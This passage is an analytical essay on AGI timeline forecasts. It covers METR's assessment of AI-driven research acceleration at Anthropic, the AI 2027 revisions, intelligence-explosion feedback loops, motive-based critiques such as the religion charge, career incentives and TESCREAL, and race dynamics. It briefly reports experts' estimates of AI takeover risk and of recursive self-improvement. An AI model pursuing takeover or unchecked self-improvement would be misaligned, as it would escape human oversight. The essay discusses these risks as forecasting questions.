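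The November revision responded to a single report. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

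They supported the new dates with several calculations, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. One gave a median of February 2027 and another mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

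The public part of the case rests largely on index scores. Mowshowitz (2026) admits in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores for public models alone could reflect one jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Walsh's quibble about scales also applies, since twice as many points a month means twice the progress only if every point represents an equal step.

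The return to 2027 doesn't show that the original curve was right. Time horizons at the end of 2025 were well below it, while research speed-up in late 2026 was ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deserve credit for publishing a model detailed enough to be proved wrong on specific points, and for reporting its errors in both directions. But their dates moved by about two years and back within twenty months, which is a good reason to doubt any forecast of this kind that is precise to the year.

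### The disagreement in November 2026

METR's assessment and the advances in mathematics persuaded several other people to change their forecasts. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Even his revised dates are later than those in *AI 2027*.

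Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he told Patel in an interview that a takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Neither statement gives a median date for superintelligence. Christiano was calling for a pause, and someone could reasonably call for one while thinking there is only a modest chance of disaster within three years.

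Croxton (2026) also reported the change of mood in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article on the news site Defense One, citing experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. "As soon as" gives the earliest plausible date, which can be many years before the most likely one. Mowshowitz makes this distinction explicit, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warning against plans that fail if it comes later.

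The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of reaching a similar milestone a year sooner. The two sides' probabilities for the next few years therefore differ by a factor of perhaps two or three, although their medians, 2027 and 2040, are 13 years apart.

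### From faster research to an explosion

The largest remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes an initial speed-up, which comes from replacing slow human researchers, from acceleration that continues afterwards. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't show whether progress will keep getting faster, because further improvements may become harder to find.

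Davidson and his co-authors describe three feedback loops that could sustain the acceleration, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or, with robots, builds more chip factories. The software loop is the fastest, since training a new model takes about three months, while building new factories takes years. They consider it about 50 percent likely that software alone could sustain acceleration, about 75 percent with chip design added, and about 90 percent with all three. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

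The 50 percent depends on how much progress extra research produces. Their central estimate is that doubling the research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research, growth follows the same rule as in the chipmaking example, with an exponent of 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is this number of doublings. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the last, which is close to the superexponential example. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and the explosion dies out. The range includes both outcomes, so a superexponential curve is plausible but unconfirmed.

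AI has not yet taken over all the research, either. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought, with some uncertainty, that it probably could not fully automate AI research and development. But AI now proves major theorems and does much of the coding at leading laboratories. These achievements are strong evidence against the longest timelines, especially those of researchers who expected machines to need another century for such work or never to manage it. Anyone who still expects a long wait has to argue from AI's poor judgement or unreliability, the difficulty of physical work, or slow adoption.

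The same measurements make Kurzweil's date of 2029 plausible but do not confirm the method he used to reach it. He currently estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months. At that rate, it grew about 2.4-fold in the twenty months when the time horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the two quantities have different units, but cheaper chips can explain only part of the gain. Companies also spent far more on computing and found better ways to train models. Kurzweil did expect better software and rising investment, but the chip-price curve behind his date does not measure either of them.

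## Whether hype, faith or career interests explain the disagreement

Forecasters who have all seen METR's graph still disagree by more than a decade about when machines will surpass people. When evidence can't settle a dispute, people often explain it by their opponents' motives, and Fisher and Severini collect several examples from this one. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could destroy humanity, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and calls himself "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, thinks the pessimists are either naive or running companies that would profit if regulation kept out new competitors.

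### The religion charge

The most popular accusation, that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", began as a joke in a novel. SF Encyclopedia traces the phrase to a character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998). The Rapture is the moment when, some Christians believe, God will lift the faithful into heaven. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a later book by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow that took its title from the joke, calls the original use "clearly dismissive and ironic". MacLeod's nerds turn out to be right and become superhuman minds, though people who quote the line seldom mention this.

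Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a serious study of the comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live there. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. Geraci and Robinson later named some of the religious texts he had in mind, including Revelation and 4 Ezra.

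Kurzweil fits this pattern well. He regards the biological body as a limitation, expects people to merge with machines, and thinks intelligence will eventually fill the universe. He has also said he intends to bring back his dead father. When documentary makers asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Chalmers fits much less well, because his argument for superintelligence requires none of the three elements and he allows that people may decide not to build it.

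In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading comes from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. This could explain why the public finds the story familiar, but not why people disagree over dates, because Kurzweil and most of his critics grew up in that culture. The Maes–Garreau law links predicted dates to the fear of death, but Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence of this link.

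Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute attacked the reasons for the belief instead of its resemblance to religion. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue in four steps:

1. The singularity is "weighty" and "unseen", meaning that it would matter enormously and nobody has observed it.
2. People can have good grounds for believing in such an event only through sound argument or direct perception. Someone who believes without either is a fideist, a person who relies on faith.
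3. The arguments for the singularity fail, and nobody has perceived anything that supports it.
4. Belief in the singularity therefore rests on faith, which may be acceptable in religion but not in science or engineering.

The third step matters most, and its force depends on what counts as a sound argument. The Bringsjords' strictest standard is a proof, which no forecast of a new technology could meet, but they also describe a more moderate standard, an argument with evident force. In the full chapter, in the collection by Eden and colleagues, they and a co-author object that Chalmers's first premise isn't certain, since human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can. But Chalmers had offered only a probability. Vinge replied in the same collection that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future should consider several scenarios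 and watch for signs of each.

The Bringsjords thought that the signs of 2011 counted against the singularity, because a "sharp toddler" could easily outdo any computer at conversation. That was accurate at the time, but by the same standard today's evidence counts in favour, since people in short tests now often mistake a language model for a human. The full chapter maintains that believers are fideists whatever happens. This is possible, because someone can guess correctly for bad reasons, but it makes the charge a criticism of how believers reached their view, not evidence about whether the singularity will occur.

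Yudkowsky had complained about such labels in 2007. After describing his three schools, he added a mocking fourth, "Apocalyptism", for readers who learn about the singularity from a blog post about a newspaper article and conclude that it is "geek religion". Opponents can dispute the premises behind each real school's conclusion, but the fourth has no premises to dispute. Yudkowsky was right that calling a belief religious doesn't identify a mistake in it, although he had invited the label by announcing an "Interim Meaning of Life" at seventeen.

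The word "faith" would be fair for someone who would keep the belief whatever happened. It is harder to show that this is true of Kurzweil than his language suggests. He calls the singularity a "destiny", but he has also made a public bet on 2029 that he could lose.

### Who profits from an early date

The journalist John Horgan made both the religious charge and a commercial one in *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American. He had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit and found him "all too sincere". Horgan later wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or was repeating them to sell books, lectures, consulting, courses, films and health supplements.

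If forecasts were set to sell books, their dates should keep moving back, because a prediction for twenty years away can sell books for years, while one for next year can soon be proved wrong. Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing have moved back in this way, and he co-founded a company that sells supplements in that field. But someone who sincerely hoped to avoid dying might also postpone the dates. Kurzweil has not postponed his forecast for human-level AI. In 1999 he predicted it for 2029, which is now three years away.

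Horgan's better argument didn't depend on motives. Kurzweil had claimed that the genome's small size keeps the brain's design manageable. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept discovering further layers of complexity, and that doctors had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. This was a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's timetable for medicine and for copying the brain, but AI turned out not to depend on either.

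Financial incentives can also make forecasts more accurate. Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his own inventions, and an inventor who gets the timing wrong loses money. A speaker who sells forecasts has less of this incentive, because the fee is paid long before anyone can check them.

Career interests matter more now that the most prominent popular advocates run AI companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute founded by computer scientist Timnit Gebru, mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars. Farrell recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit so that it would not neglect the dangers of AI, but that "the incentives shifted as the funding flooded in".

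Altman's June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In it he predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The event horizon metaphor doesn't suit these year-by-year forecasts, since in Vinge's sense nobody can see past an event horizon. By July 2026 Altman was saying that people were already in the singularity, and Musk, who runs a competing AI company, had named 2026 as the year of AGI.

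Altman correctly predicted that AI would produce new insights in 2026, as its results in mathematics show, but he was wrong that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. He had a financial interest in both predictions, so knowing about it would not have helped anyone tell which would prove correct.

A speaker's motive reduces how much a listener can learn from a statement. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within two years learns less from a company leader's prediction that it will arrive by then if the leader has a motive to say so.

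| How likely the leader is to announce AGI within two years | If it is coming | If it is not | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader speaks only on good evidence | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| The leader tends to exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The leader would announce it regardless | 90% | 90% | 20% |

In the last row the announcement carries no information, so the listener should go back to the original 20 percent. The calculation never puts the probability below that. Someone who concludes that AGI must be far away because the people announcing it want investment is treating an uninformative announcement as evidence against what it claims.

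Warnings can serve a company's interests too, as Andreessen alleges. In a September 2026 interview quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Altman said he gets nervous at rumours that people think they have "sufficiently solved alignment" because their model "is a nice guy". Alignment is the problem of giving AI acceptable aims. His remark could be a sincere worry, a criticism of a competitor, or both. If self-interest can explain both promises and warnings, it doesn't help predict which a company leader will make.

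People are less likely to say things they don't believe when they stand to lose by saying them, so such statements are more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. In 2025 he published *AI 2027*. Hinton, who was 75 and had less of a career to lose, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 30–50 years to 5–20.

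These cases count against the theory that people name early dates only for money. They are evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly wrong. Yudkowsky was sincere but wrong about nanotechnology, and Kokotajlo has moved his dates by about two years and then back.

### Caution and academic careers

Academics also have careers to protect. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Goertzel responded to both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), observing that the great majority of AI researchers "remain deeply skeptical" of optimism like Kurzweil's.

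Fisher and Severini take this remark as evidence of an academic bias against engaging with very long-term views of history, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Goertzel was describing researchers in industry as well as universities, so academic careers can't be the whole explanation, and being sceptical of an idea is different from refusing to discuss it. McDermott's and Goertzel's articles also appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field, and together filled twenty pages. Goertzel was not a neutral observer either. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that he told that year's Singularity Summit he had seven years left of the ten he had allowed in 2006 for reaching a positive singularity.

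Fisher and Severini have a better case about the humanities and social sciences. Historians and philosophers of technology were well placed to examine claims about centuries of progress, but they mostly dismissed the questions, especially those from people in the technology industry. The debate therefore developed "without the more conservative, disciplining effects of academic discussion and publication". Its participants invented their own methods and vocabulary, which made it even easier for academics to ignore them.

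The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis supports this diagnosis. They argued for years about which curve to fit to a list of cosmic milestones, and a historian might have asked much sooner who had chosen the milestones. But academic discipline doesn't guarantee accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala, for example, misread a column of data, and the error remained until Katja Grace reused the data.

Some researchers avoid the subject for reasons unrelated to their reputations. Fisher and Severini mention the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts. An outsider can't easily tell such restraint from fear of ridicule, since both lead a researcher to say nothing about 2045.

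Academics and company employees also disagree about timelines. One explanation is that companies pay people to be optimistic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who had worked with Armstrong and Sotala on AI predictions, suggested another to Fortune (2025), that people who are already very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take a job at one of the companies building on them. The same reasoning applies to academics. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher quoted in the article, thinks computers will take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever", and someone with that view has less reason to join a company that is trying to achieve it.

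One-time surveys of employees and professors can't distinguish these explanations. The best evidence would come from people who changed jobs. If pay shapes opinion, their timelines should shorten after they join an AI company and lengthen after they leave. After leaving, Kokotajlo and Hinton continued to warn that powerful AI might come soon, but two well-known cases aren't a representative sample.

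Some of the moderates discussed how they wanted to appear, which makes it easier to examine whether they were seeking respectability. Bostrom deliberately avoided the word "singularity" in his book and his survey. A news site had already interpreted the 2009 effort to gain distance from Kurzweil as a bid to be taken seriously.

A change in someone's vocabulary is weak evidence that their reasoning has changed. Fisher and Severini's example is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he avoids Singularitarian language and often writes like a social scientist, explaining technological growth by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors. By their account, he still treats exponential growth as certain and its consequences as nearly impossible to control.

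A wish for respectability doesn't fully explain Bostrom's change of tone, since he also stopped calculating dates from hardware. It explains Chalmers's caution even less well. Chalmers was already a famous philosopher, he put "The Singularity" in the title of a journal article, and he said he expected a long wait because suitable algorithms were lacking.

Researchers have a reason to prefer late dates, even without intending to deceive anyone. A professor who wrongly predicts AI within five years will face criticism from colleagues, while one who says it will take fifty will probably have retired before anyone can check. If AI arrives earlier than that, most of the profession will have made the same mistake. This may partly explain why experts have recently underestimated AI. They may also have simply misjudged it, since superforecasters, most of whom have no standing in AI research to protect,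 underestimated it by more.

### One ideological family

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres reject the division between popular advocates and moderates altogether. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven belief systems that they regard as one bundle. The first three letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism, and the rest for:

- cosmism, which hopes for the spread of transformed minds through space;
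- rationalism, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good;
- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics.

Their thesis, as DAIR summarises it, is that much of the drive to build AGI comes from values rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes persist among the builders of AGI, who create harmful systems and concentrate power while evading accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to this bundle of ideologies. Globaia's guide to the thesis, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*,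 adds that the companies have no agreed definition of what they are racing to build.

Some of the movement's claimed history is accurate, and so are the personal connections. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky got the name "Singularitarian" from an Extropian, and Bostrom was once a transhumanist.

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan, is the most detailed objection. It appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks that delaying it leads to deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech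 would be obvious to a medieval peasant. A name for such shared assumptions can help outsiders follow the argument.

Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who want a left-wing futurism, also complain that the label combines philosophies with incompatible principles and encourages conspiracy theories.

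Brennan also thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. People who think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years will worry about it more than climate change, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever their ethics. Torres has accused longtermists of sacrificing living people for tiny chances of a vast future. Brennan answers that hardly anyone works on AI risk because of a one-in-a-billion chance, since most people in the field expect advanced AI well before 2100. If Brennan is right, beliefs about timelines explain much of what Gebru and Torres attribute to ideology.

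The bundle also can't explain the dispute over timelines, because a shared belief doesn't explain a disagreement. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all belong to it, yet Kurzweil gives a year, Bostrom gives probabilities and Yudkowsky gives neither. A common ideology may be why all three consider the question important. The eugenics connection, if it is as strong as Gebru and Torres say, is a reason to examine whose interests AI companies serve, but it has no bearing on whether machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 or 2060.

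People inside and outside the family can also hold similar policy positions. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

### Forecasts that change the race

Predictions about AI can influence the people who build it, whereas predicting an eclipse can't affect when it happens. Fisher and Severini think this influence is the greatest danger of treating AGI as inevitable. Companies and governments that believe AGI is coming have a strong incentive to build it first, as Vinge noticed in 1993. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was.

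Excited talk about imminent AGI could start a race between two companies even if neither learns anything new about the technology. Suppose a company values developing AI slowly and safely at 10, joining a hurried race at 4, and losing to a rival at 0. If it thinks the probability that its rival will race is *q*, then waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, so racing is better whenever *q* is above 0.6. At a *q* of 0.5, the company waits. If the talk raises its estimate to 0.7, it races, and the rival then has a good reason to race as well.

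The history of the AI companies offers some support for this. In Farrell's account, some OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI had come to care too little about the danger, so fear of AI produced two of the leading competitors. Belief may even help early forecasts come true, since investors who believe them provide money that could speed up the work. But belief can't produce a machine that is impossible to build, and human-level AI did not arrive in the twentieth century despite decades of confident predictions.

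Fisher and Severini hope that better understanding how uncertain the forecasts are will give governments room to decide what happens. More modest forecasts might not be enough. In the example, the company races if it thinks there is even a 60 percent chance that its rival will. Chalmers's audience at West Point thought that the mere possibility of a foreign rival would rule out a ban. An agreement that lets each side check what the other is doing would lower *q* directly, however far away AGI is.

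Critics also say that predicting an early singularity distracts people from present problems. Farrell complains that the British government's AI summit in November 2023 focused on existential risk and AI's transformative promise, and left other issues to a side event called the "AI Fringe". Kersting is likewise far more worried about harm from existing systems, such as discrimination.

Warning too late also does harm, because an international agreement of the kind MIRI wants could take years to negotiate. If being caught unprepared would be 20 times as bad as the burden of preparing for an early arrival, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an early arrival is above 5 percent. A forecaster who assures governments that they have until 2060 can therefore do serious damage even if 2060 is the most likely date. Warnings can also prompt a quick response. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general,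 responded within two weeks to the 2023 statement on extinction risk and proposed steps towards governing AI globally.

Exaggerating timelines is unjustified, because the case for preparing depends on the size of the risk, not on a particular year. A forecaster who sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030 can ask for the same preparations as one who says it will arrive in 2030. If it has not arrived by the start of 2031, governments will have less reason to ignore the first forecaster's next warning.
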